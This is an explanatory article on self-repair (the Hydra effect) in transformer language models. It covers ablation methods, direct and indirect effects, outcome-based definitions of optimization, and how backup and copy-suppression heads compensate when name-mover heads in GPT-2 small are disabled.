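# Self-repair and the Hydra effect in language models: restoring a target or redundant circuitry

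## How a transformer's parts are disabled and their effects measured

Self-repair appears when researchers switch off one part of a language model while it processes text. Later parts change their outputs, and the model's final output suffers less than switching off that part would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one version after the many-headed monster of Greek myth. In this version, researchers remove a whole attention layer, and a later attention layer increases its contribution.

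Given the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", a model should continue with "baseball". Suppose that the vector written by one attention layer, taken alone, raises the score of "baseball", and an experimenter overwrites it with a vector from an unrelated prompt. The score often drops by much less than the layer was adding, because later layers change their own output. One would expect it to drop by at least that amount, and perhaps by more, since later layers may have depended on the original vector.

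Self-repair looks like a system returning to a target, as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. Some definitions of optimization count a system as optimizing if it tends towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even after disturbances. Another possibility is simply redundancy. A model may contain several routes by which the same information reaches the output, so disabling one leaves the others working. It is hard to judge which description fits self-repair without knowing exactly what an experimenter changes and measures.

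### The forward pass and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard design for language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, goes once through a fixed sequence of layers without changing the weights, the numbers learned in training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, accordingly treat the pass as a deterministic causal model. The word "repair" is therefore slightly misleading, because a later layer whose output changes after an earlier one is disabled is computing the same function on a different input.

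The pass begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding, which is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and can run to tens of thousands in a large one. From there each token position has its own running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. At the end of the pass, the stream at a given position is

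final stream = embedding + attention layer 1 + MLP layer 1 + attention layer 2 + MLP layer 2 + …

where each term stands for what that layer wrote. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. In the Wagner prompt, a head can read from the stream at "Wagner" and write some of that information into the stream at "of", where the model makes its prediction. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back into the stream. Each intermediate number corresponds to a neuron, and the layer's output is the sum of the neurons' contributions.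 A "component" is anything that adds to the stream, from a single neuron to a whole attention layer.

Before the model reads off its scores, it normalizes the final stream. Under RMSNorm, the simpler of two common methods, it divides the stream z, a vector of d numbers, by

σ(z) = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d)

and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries before dividing, and adds a learned constant at the end. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything in LayerNorm except the division folds into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division does not, because the divisor depends on the whole stream. Change one component's output and σ changes, and with it the scale of every other component's contribution, which is how normalization alone can produce some self-repair.

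An unembedding matrix then turns the normalized stream into scores called logits. The matrix holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, and the logit of "baseball" is the dot product of the "baseball" vector with the stream. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the average logit before measuring, so that a uniform shift isn't mistaken for a change in the answer.

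### What goes in place of the missing signal

Researchers ablate a component by overwriting its output during a forward pass and letting the pass continue. They have to supply a replacement value because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. They mostly choose among three replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the easiest method to implement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. If a head writes nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, as some may, later layers have always run with that vector present. Zeroing the head's output removes that vector as well as whatever the head wrote for the particular prompt.

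Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, which the experimenter records in a separate run. Both methods keep the residual stream closer to its usual range. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt asks for somebody's sport, the average output can still indicate that a sport comes next, and only the information about which sport is lost.

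Resampling has a hazard of its own, since a vector from a prompt about a golfer may actively promote "golf". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes information about the prompt, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false information, or by creating a mixture of signals that no training text ever produced. Their own alternative is to insert whichever constant vector disturbs the model's predictions least on average. A more common precaution is to resample many times. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the effects. (This differs from mean ablation, because the later layers are nonlinear: the average effect of 15 replacements is generally not the effect of the average replacement.)

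Ahmad and colleagues place all three ablation methods on one scale, which runs from a signal's normal strength through neutral to its opposite. They say each method sets the signal to a point on that scale that depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice. A measurement of self-repair is therefore specific to the combination of component, prompt and ablation method, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same result from a different method.

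### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for measuring the damage come from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates them with a contraceptive pill that may promote blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots too. The pill's total effect on the risk of clots could therefore be small even if its direct effect were large. Similarly, an ablation can have a large direct effect on a model's output but a small total effect if later layers compensate for it.

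A forward pass makes an unusually convenient causal graph. Every component's output is a node, arrows run from earlier components to later ones and on to the logit, and the experimenter knows every function exactly and can set any node to any value. Write Y for the logit of interest, Z for the output of the component under study, and M for the outputs of all the others. The clean run, with no intervention, gives the values z and m. The notation do(Z = z̃) means that the experimenter sets Z to the replacement z̃ whatever its inputs are, and m̃ stands for the values that the other components then take. The three effects are

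total effect = Y(do(Z = z̃)) − Y(clean)

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z̃, M = m)) − Y(clean)

indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(clean)

To measure the total effect, the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter ablates the component but holds every other component at its clean value. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the component's clean output and sets the other components to the values they would have had if it were ablated.

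A head that writes into the stream at "Wagner" has no direct effect on the next-token logit, because the model computes that logit from the stream at "of". A later head has to move the information to "of" before it can affect the logit.

Pearl showed that the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect in linear models, but not necessarily in nonlinear ones. A transformer is far from linear, but its logits are a nearly linear function of the sum of its layers' outputs.

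### Why a logit splits into direct effects

Hold the normalization factor σ at its clean value. Let w be the unembedding vector of the token in question, with the learned normalization weights folded in, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the components' outputs, the embedding included. Then, leaving aside a constant that LayerNorm adds,

logit = w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / σ = (w · c₁) / σ + (w · c₂) / σ + … + (w · cₙ) / σ

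Each term on the right is one component's direct effect in the clean run, meaning the amount its output alone adds to the logit. If the experimenter replaces c₁ with c̃₁ and holds everything else fixed, only the first term changes, by w · (c̃₁ − c₁) / σ. Zero ablation sets that term to zero, and resampling from an unrelated prompt usually brings it close to zero, because the inserted vector rarely points towards the right answer. In both cases, the component's direct effect changes by roughly minus its clean value.

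The layers' outputs are added together, even though each layer is nonlinear inside, so the direct and indirect effects sum exactly to the total effect when σ is held fixed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, decompose the logit this way in models of three to four billion parameters, and their terms sum to the model's own logit to within 0.05. They call the sum an accounting identity, which does not test whether an explanation of the model is right.

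Freezing σ can distort the measured effect, though. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen-σ figure for each attention head with a stricter one, which they got by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The gap between the two averaged about half the size of the effect in GPT-2 Small, and was zero in a copy they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda use the frozen factor for direct effects, so their figure for self-repair includes the effect of any change in σ after an ablation.

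### Self-repair as a difference

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the part of the logit's change that the ablated component's own direct effect does not account for:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the logit in the ablated run minus the logit in the clean run (the total effect), and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In the paper's worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. Ablating the head removes that contribution, so ΔDE is about −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else changed, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount that the later components and the normalization factor together restored.

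The same head could also have given other results:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response downstream |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the logit ends above its clean value |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |

The meaning of a negative self-repair figure depends on the sign of the head's direct effect. If the head was raising the right answer's logit, a negative figure can indicate breakage, in which the logit falls by more than the head was contributing because later components relied on its output and work worse without it. A spoofing replacement could have the same result. If the head was lowering the logit, a negative figure can instead indicate compensation. For example, removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair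 is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which means the rest of the model offset part of the expected rise.

The figure is also a net value, equal to the summed changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers plus any contribution from the shift in normalization. A value of 0.3 might come from one head that adds 0.3, or from several that add 0.7 while others lose 0.4, and later components can change considerably even when the value is zero. McGrath and colleagues use a closely related measure, the compensatory effect, which sums the changes in later attention and MLP layers but leaves out normalization, so numbers from the two measures are not directly comparable.

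Both measures capture only the repair of direct effects, a limitation that Rushing and Nanda acknowledge for their own work. An early head may matter only because later heads use what it writes. Its direct effect is then near zero, so if disabling it lowers the logit, the formula counts the whole loss as breakage. If another head supplied the same information instead, the logit would not change, and the formula would give a self-repair of zero.

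## What outcome-based definitions of optimization require

A self-repair score measures how much of a loss the rest of the model compensates for. Returning to a target is a stronger property, and how much stronger depends on the definition. Outcome-based definitions judge a system by where it ends up, whatever goes on inside it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives one that suits self-repair well, because it depends on how a system responds to a disturbance.

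### Targets, basins and perturbations

The definition starts with a configuration space, the set of all states the system could be in. This space contains a small target set inside a larger basin of attraction. An optimizing system tends to move into the target set from anywhere in the basin, even if something disturbs it on the way. But a large enough disturbance can push the system out of the basin and permanently keep it from the target set.

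Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley, where the valley is the basin and its lowest point is the target. A more elaborate example is a building crew in a sealed site with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. A satellite doesn't meet Flint's definition, since a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Neither do moving billiard balls, which come to rest in a different arrangement if anyone shifts one of them.

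Flint considers the whole system, including both what does the optimizing and what it acts on, and the two may not be separable. For example, a tree can grow back after someone cuts it at the base of the trunk, but no particular part of the tree does the optimizing.

### A program that recovers from interference

His main computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a number in whichever direction lowers a given function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2 ≈ 1.414 and at −√2, and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), so each step computes

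new x = x − s · 4x(x² − 2)

where s is the step size. Flint's code starts at x = 1 with s = 0.001. A larger step of 0.05 makes the run short enough to follow by hand. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the first step adds 0.2. Suppose that after the third step someone opens a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 1.8:

| Step | Left alone | Overwritten after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
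| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 1.393, then 1.800 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.354 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.399 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.411 |
| 7 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The slope at 1.8 is about 8.93, so the next step subtracts 0.446 and lands slightly below the root. The estimate then climbs back. Close to the root, each step removes about 80% of the remaining error. The source of the error doesn't matter, because the program uses only the current value of x. By contrast, overwriting a variable in the middle of an ordinary program will usually cause a crash or a wrong answer, unless the program never uses that variable again.

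With s = 0.05, the basin covers the values between 0 and about 2.6, all of which lead back to 1.414. Overwriting the estimate with 3 makes the next value −1.2, and the program then settles on −1.414. Overwriting it with 4 makes the estimate jump to −7.2, then to 64.6, and it never comes back. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. His smaller step widens the basin, but it doesn't help if the estimate is zero or negative.

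He proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb disturbances, and how large those disturbances can be. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target that it can reach equally well.

The square-root program is robust along one dimension, the current estimate. It is highly dual, since the code is the engine that does the optimizing and the estimate is the object being optimized. It is also retargetable, because changing the 2 in its formula to a 3 makes the estimate converge to about 1.732 instead. A ball in a valley has no such setting. A tree is more retargetable than the ball but less than the program, because giving it a new leaf shape would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells.

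All of this comes in degrees. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system cope with a barrier across the slope, which gravity alone could not. It also makes the system more fragile in another respect, since flipping one critical bit in the robot's memory might disable it.

Flint classes a feed-forward neural network that identifies faces in images as an AI system but not an optimizing system, a distinction that matters for language models. He doesn't argue for this classification, but the contrast with the square-root program suggests the reason. If someone overwrites an intermediate value in a feed-forward network, the later layers would probably just compute with the wrong number.

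A transformer's forward pass is also feed-forward, and ablation is the same kind of interference. But later layers sometimes offset the change, so self-repair looks like an exception to Flint's classification.

### Improbable outcomes and internal search

An older definition ignores disturbances altogether. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them, and counts how many are at least as good as the one that actually came about. The measure is

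optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Achieving the second best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization, and achieving a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20. A language model that ranks the one correct token first in a vocabulary of 50,000 scores 15.6 bits.

These figures depend on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several measures of this type, assumes a default probability distribution over outcomes, such as what would happen if nobody acted. If the default for the Wagner prompt is a random choice among twenty sports instead of all 50,000 tokens, the same answer scores only 4.3 bits.

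Flint contrasts Yudkowsky's definition, which measures how improbable the final state is, with his own, which considers whether the system would still have reached that state after a disturbance. On Yudkowsky's measure, a model that gives the right answer scores 15.6 bits whether or not it would still give that answer after losing a single head. One could also apply the measure to an ablated run, but if the correct token fell from first place to third, the score would drop only to 14.0 bits, even though the model would now give the wrong answer.

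The improbability measure also has trouble identifying which part of a system does the optimizing. Daniel Filan, another writer on AI safety, asked whether it would count a person's liver as an optimizer of their income, since nobody earns much without one. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of which organ does the optimizing may have no answer. Similarly, if ablating an attention head lowers the right answer's logit, that shows that the head contributes to the answer, but not that it is optimizing for anything.

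*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) instead defines an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

### The marble in the bowl

Philosophers of biology had reached something close to Flint's definition decades earlier. They wanted to explain how an organism or a machine could have a goal without a mind intending it and without the future causing the past. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) traces one influential answer to 1940s cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Gerd Sommerhoff developed that answer in 1950, and Ernest Nagel was still defending it in 1977.

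Nagel's version has two main conditions. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. His standard example is the water content of blood, which stays close to 90%. When it drifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

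A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back after a push. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel conceded that if such systems counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Appealing to human interest doesn't help much, since caring whether the marble returns to the bottom doesn't give it a goal.

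Nagel's solution, which Okasha traces to Sommerhoff, was a further condition called orthogonality. Roughly, the variables that govern the system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The condition is meant to exclude cases in which simple physical law does all the work. Bedau tries several ways of making it precise and finds that each lets in too much or shuts out too much:

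- Requiring two independent variables excludes a simple pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature.
- Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum but admits a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath it.
- Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum. It also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.

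Nagel's last attempt was to require that the balance between disturbance and correction come from how the system is put together. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. But a marble's tendency to return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on how its system is put together, since the marble would not return if the bowl were smashed. Bedau thinks the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

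Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system by his definition, though a weak one. *Defining optimization*, a statement of research problems, similarly accepts that systems with attractors (sets of states that a system settles into) are optimizers, but describes them as boring and agents as the more interesting class. In a review posted below Flint's essay, a critic argues that agents differ from other optimizing systems because they learn. An agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

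Passing Flint's test would therefore establish little about whether self-repair involves a goal. Complicated machinery isn't strong evidence of a goal either, because a system can have several independent parts that all push it back towards the same state and still have no goal, as the magnetic pendulum shows.

### Objections to the definition

The same critic points out that the phrase "despite perturbations" adds nothing to the definition. A perturbed system that is still inside the basin is at a new starting point, and the definition already requires it to reach the target from there. This seems logically right, but the phrase is still useful in practice because nobody can map the basin of a large neural network. Researchers have to learn about it by perturbing the network and watching what happens.

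Other readers object that the definition requires change over time. A system has to go from an initial state to a final one, but the mathematical problem of finding the lowest point of a function has no such states. Physical systems do change over time, so the requirement is only a minor restriction for them. Flint also allows a finite horizon, under which a system qualifies if it tends towards its target up to some time T.

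The order of layers in a forward pass is a natural substitute for time. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout, so its states after layer 5 and layer 20 are points in the same space. But the comparison with gradient descent is loose. The square-root program repeats one rule for as many steps as necessary, while a transformer applies a different function once at each layer and stops after the last one, whether or not anything has recovered.

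The choice of configuration space causes more trouble. Adding ten binary variables that a program resets to zero at every step makes the basin 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large without enlarging the target set. The system then seems far more powerful, even though the resets do nothing useful. The natural fix is to use the simplest adequate description of the system, which would leave out the added variables, but two observers could still disagree about which description is simplest.

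In a transformer with RMSNorm, the scale of the residual stream just before the final normalization is very like a dummy variable, because doubling or halving the whole stream there leaves every logit unchanged. Strictly speaking, the model returns to its clean output after any such rescaling, but it would be odd to conclude that it was optimizing for that output.

Comparing the sizes of a target and its basin is difficult when the space is infinite. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends in a small interval around the root. The interval (the target) contains as many points as the whole set of positive numbers (the basin), even though the algorithm has clearly narrowed the range of possible values.

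One can measure lengths instead of counting points, but must first choose a bounded range. The program above starts anywhere between 0 and 2.6 and ends within 0.001 of the root, which narrows the range by a factor of 1,300, or about ten bits. A residual stream is a list of real numbers, so a claim about the size of its basin also depends on the range chosen.

Trivial attractors, such as the marble, are another problem. The temperature of a metal bar, for example, will even out from almost any starting pattern. At the extreme, someone could call whatever a system happened to do its target. *Defining optimization* says this is probably not a serious threat, but that a good definition should deal with it.

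Flint's definition requires a system to reach its target despite disturbances, which excludes the billiard balls because moving one changes their final arrangement. The target set must also be small, which excludes the universe's drift towards maximum disorder. Nearly all of the universe's possible states are already highly disordered, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Neither requirement obviously excludes the metal bar, and it may be best to accept the bar as a weak case alongside the marble.

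Finally, the definition excludes programs that solve an optimization problem in one shot. To minimize x² − 6x, a program can differentiate it, set 2x − 6 to zero and return x = 3. If someone changes the 6 in 2x − 6 to an 8 partway through, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the error, so the program isn't an optimizing system under the definition.

It could be made to fit Flint's definition by treating the computer's memory as the configuration space, with whatever the output register happened to contain as the starting point and the correct answer in that register as the target. But then any deterministic program that overwrites its output register would also qualify. It seems better to concede that the definition picks out systems that recover from disturbances, which is a different property from solving problems well. A forward pass could be excellent at finding the right token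 and still not meet the definition.

### Three toy networks

Some very small networks make it clearer what a self-repair score can and can't distinguish. In each of them, an experimenter ablates one part, P, by setting its output to zero.

P and D are duplicates that each write 1 to the residual stream, in a direction that has no effect on the logit by itself. A later part reads both and adds min(1, P + D) to the logit, so either one is enough. The output is min(1, 2) = 1 in the clean run and min(1, 1) = 1 after P is ablated, because D still writes 1.

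In a simple case of cancellation, part P adds 1 to the logit, and a later part N adds −0.7 times P's output. The clean output is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Without P, N has nothing to cancel, so it writes 0 and the output is 0.

In a backup circuit, one part P adds 1 to the logit, and a later part B adds 0.7(1 − p), where p is P's output. In the clean run, B adds 0 and the output is 1. Without P, B adds 0.7, so the output is 0.7.

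Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in P's direct effect:

| Network | Clean output | Output without P | Change in logit | Change in P's direct effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.7 |

The duplicates keep all of their output and score zero, because nothing downstream had to change. The other two networks have identical scores, although one loses everything and the other keeps 70%. Writing out their outputs for any value of P shows why:

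cancellation = P − 0.7P = 0.3P

backup = P + 0.7(1 − P) = 0.3P + 0.7

The slope is 0.3 in both networks, so any change in P has the same effect on both outputs. When P is 0.5, the outputs are 0.15 and 0.85. When P is reversed to −1, they are −0.3 and 0.4. The gap is always the constant term, 0.7, which disappears when the clean run is subtracted from the ablated run. Experiments that report only differences therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, however many values of P are tested. The clean run alone can distinguish them, because N already writes −0.7 there while B writes nothing. Real models contain attention heads like N and heads like B, so the distinction matters in practice.

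Whether the networks count as returning to a target depends on how the target is defined. If the target is any output within 0.35 of the clean value, both the cancellation and backup networks return to it after the ablation, since each ends up 0.3 away. If the target is instead for the right answer's logit to exceed a rival token's fixed logit of 0.2, both networks meet it in the clean run, but only the backup network meets it without P. In the cancellation network, the right answer's logit falls from 0.3 to 0. An experimenter who chose the target after seeing the results could therefore conclude either that the cancellation network returns to its target or that it does not.

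Even the backup network is robust only to the absence of P, because B responds to nothing else. If some other disturbance lowers the logit by 1 while P is still writing 1, B stays at 0 and the output falls from 1 to 0.

A network closer to the square-root program would have several backups in a row, each reading the running total and adding 0.7 times the difference between 1 and that total. With P ablated, three of them would bring the output to 0.7, then 0.91, then 0.973. They would respond the same way to a loss from any earlier source. If the experimenter ablated the first backup along with P, the other two would still bring the output to 0.91.

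## Disabling heads in circuits that have been mapped

What each part does is easy to see in a toy network, but in a real model researchers have to work out what each head does before they can tell a backup from a part that was only cancelling something. They first came across self-repair while doing this for one simple task.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it does this. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. This logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

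Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows a rule: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one left. Earlier heads detect that "John" is a repeat and pass this on to the last position, "to", where it steers later heads away from "John". Three late heads, which they call name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. These heads are labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, giving the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

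Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. It seemed odd that a model would contain heads that reliably reduce its preference for the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only guess that these heads help the model hedge its predictions.

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they had found, all at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that named three unrelated people. This kept information about the sentence's grammar but removed information about who received the drink. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

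Other heads were now supplying the answer. Wang and colleagues identified eight that had a direct influence above a 2% threshold and didn't already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mainly attend to "John". Of the two negative name movers, 10.7 now raised the score for "Mary" instead of lowering it, and the other lowered it by less than before.

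Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be responding to the knockout. They are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, and heads in one layer run in parallel, so the knockout doesn't change their output. Their measured influence can change only because later MLP layers and the final normalization handle that output differently. At least some of the apparent backup is therefore a contribution these heads were already making before the knockout.

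Wang and colleagues conjectured that the compensation comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this.

### Copy suppression

The negative heads turned out to have a more general job. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and". It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" again, because the word has already appeared.
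2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier word that the model is currently predicting, which is "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of the word it attends to, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained.

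The name movers predict "Mary", which causes the negative heads to attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Disabling the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress, and the weaker suppression offsets some of the loss. As in the toy cancellation network, this counts as self-repair even though the negative heads do nothing to restore "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a remaining gap in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

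To measure how much of the self-repair works this way, they ablated the name movers and summed the changes in all later heads' contributions to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. The same small circuit contains backup as well as cancellation. Unlike the negative heads, the backup heads attend *less* to a name that the name movers are already copying, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

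Copy suppression doesn't obviously explain why head 10.7's contribution turned positive in the original experiment, since lifting a suppression can raise a head's contribution only to zero. The head may now have been suppressing "John" more than "Mary", which would raise the difference between them.

Most backup heads do not seem to respond much to how strongly the stream already points towards "Mary", as one would expect if they were correcting an error in the answer. McDougall and colleagues split the change that an ablation makes to the name movers' output into two parts, one along the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" and one at right angles to it. They then fed each part separately into the calculation that determines where later heads attend. For most backup heads, leaving out the "Mary" direction made little difference.

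So the backup heads mostly react to something else that the name movers write, and nobody has identified it. They could still be tracking the answer indirectly, but they look more like part B in the toy example, which responded only to the absence of P, than like a part that reads the running total and adds whatever is missing.

### Ranking heads by how much more they matter

A backup head that does little in a clean run is hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because ablating it changes almost nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, get around this by ablating the primary heads first. They then rank every other head by

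growth = size of its effect with the primary heads ablated − size of its effect with them intact

A head's effect here is the change in the logits of all 50,257 tokens when the experimenter ablates that head too. If vᵢ is the change for token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the clean run, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Because this is a variance, a uniform shift in every logit contributes nothing to it. A change to the logit of a token that the model would never have picked contributes almost nothing. The method doesn't require the right answer, but someone has to supply the list of primary heads.

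Growth can separate the toy cancellation and backup networks, which had identical self-repair scores. Gong and colleagues also use a freezing test, in which they ablate the primary heads and hold a later head at its clean output, so that it can't respond. In the toy networks, the two tests give:

| Later part | Its effect with P intact | Its effect with P ablated | Loss from freezing it, with P ablated |
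|---|---|---|---|
| D (duplicate) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N (cancellation) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B (backup) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The part that cancels matters less once P is ablated, so its growth is negative. The backup and the duplicate both have positive growth, even though the duplicate's output never changes. High growth is therefore a sign of redundancy, whether or not anything responds to the ablation. Freezing detects a response but doesn't distinguish backup from cancellation, so telling all three apart takes both tests.

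Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from the indirect-object circuit and ranked the model's remaining 141 heads by comparing the model before and after the removal. A known backup had about a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. That chance was 66.5% with the best standard attribution method they tried on the intact model and 75.8% when they measured effects only after the removal, so most of the gain comes from comparing the two states.

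As a control, they also removed other heads. From 5,000 random trios, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With these trios removed, the ranking did worse than chance, at about 40%. This is good evidence that the method detects something specific to the name movers rather than a general reaction to damage.

The headline figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, though. Only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top twenty. The mismatch may partly come from the list of known backups, since Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary cut-off. Gong and colleagues found two more candidates, heads 11.1 and 11.6, when they searched for weak name movers without ablation.

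Researchers can also find these backup heads without ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers scored 93% using only clean runs. Clean runs evidently contain information about which heads are backups, even if the usual measures of importance miss it.

They used zero ablation and a slightly different set of prompts from Wang and colleagues'. The name movers directly contributed 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29. Self-repair therefore made up for 2.52 − 0.28 = 2.24, or nearly 90% of their direct contribution.

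The eight backup heads' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, about half of the total increase. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.39. Much of this second half is presumably due to the negative heads becoming less negative, in line with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found. Calling the whole effect "backup" would therefore overstate the backup heads' role by roughly a factor of two.

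Freezing the eight backups after the removal caused a further drop of 0.57, which confirms that their response matters. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 they had added, perhaps because even later heads compensated for the freezing. Similarly, one negative head in the circuit often compensates for the other, because ablating 10.7 leaves more for 11.10 to suppress.

The results beyond this circuit are weaker. Gong and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-2 small with four sets of primary heads and three forms of prompt for each. They compared each head's growth with the loss from freezing that head alone. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some mismatch is expected because a duplicate has high growth and repairs nothing. Even so, a head's growth is a poor predictor of how much repair it does.

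They also tested eight other models of up to eight billion parameters. In these models, the primary heads were induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token when it last appeared. After removing the top four, they removed ten more heads that their method had selected. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, between 1.9 and 22 times as much.

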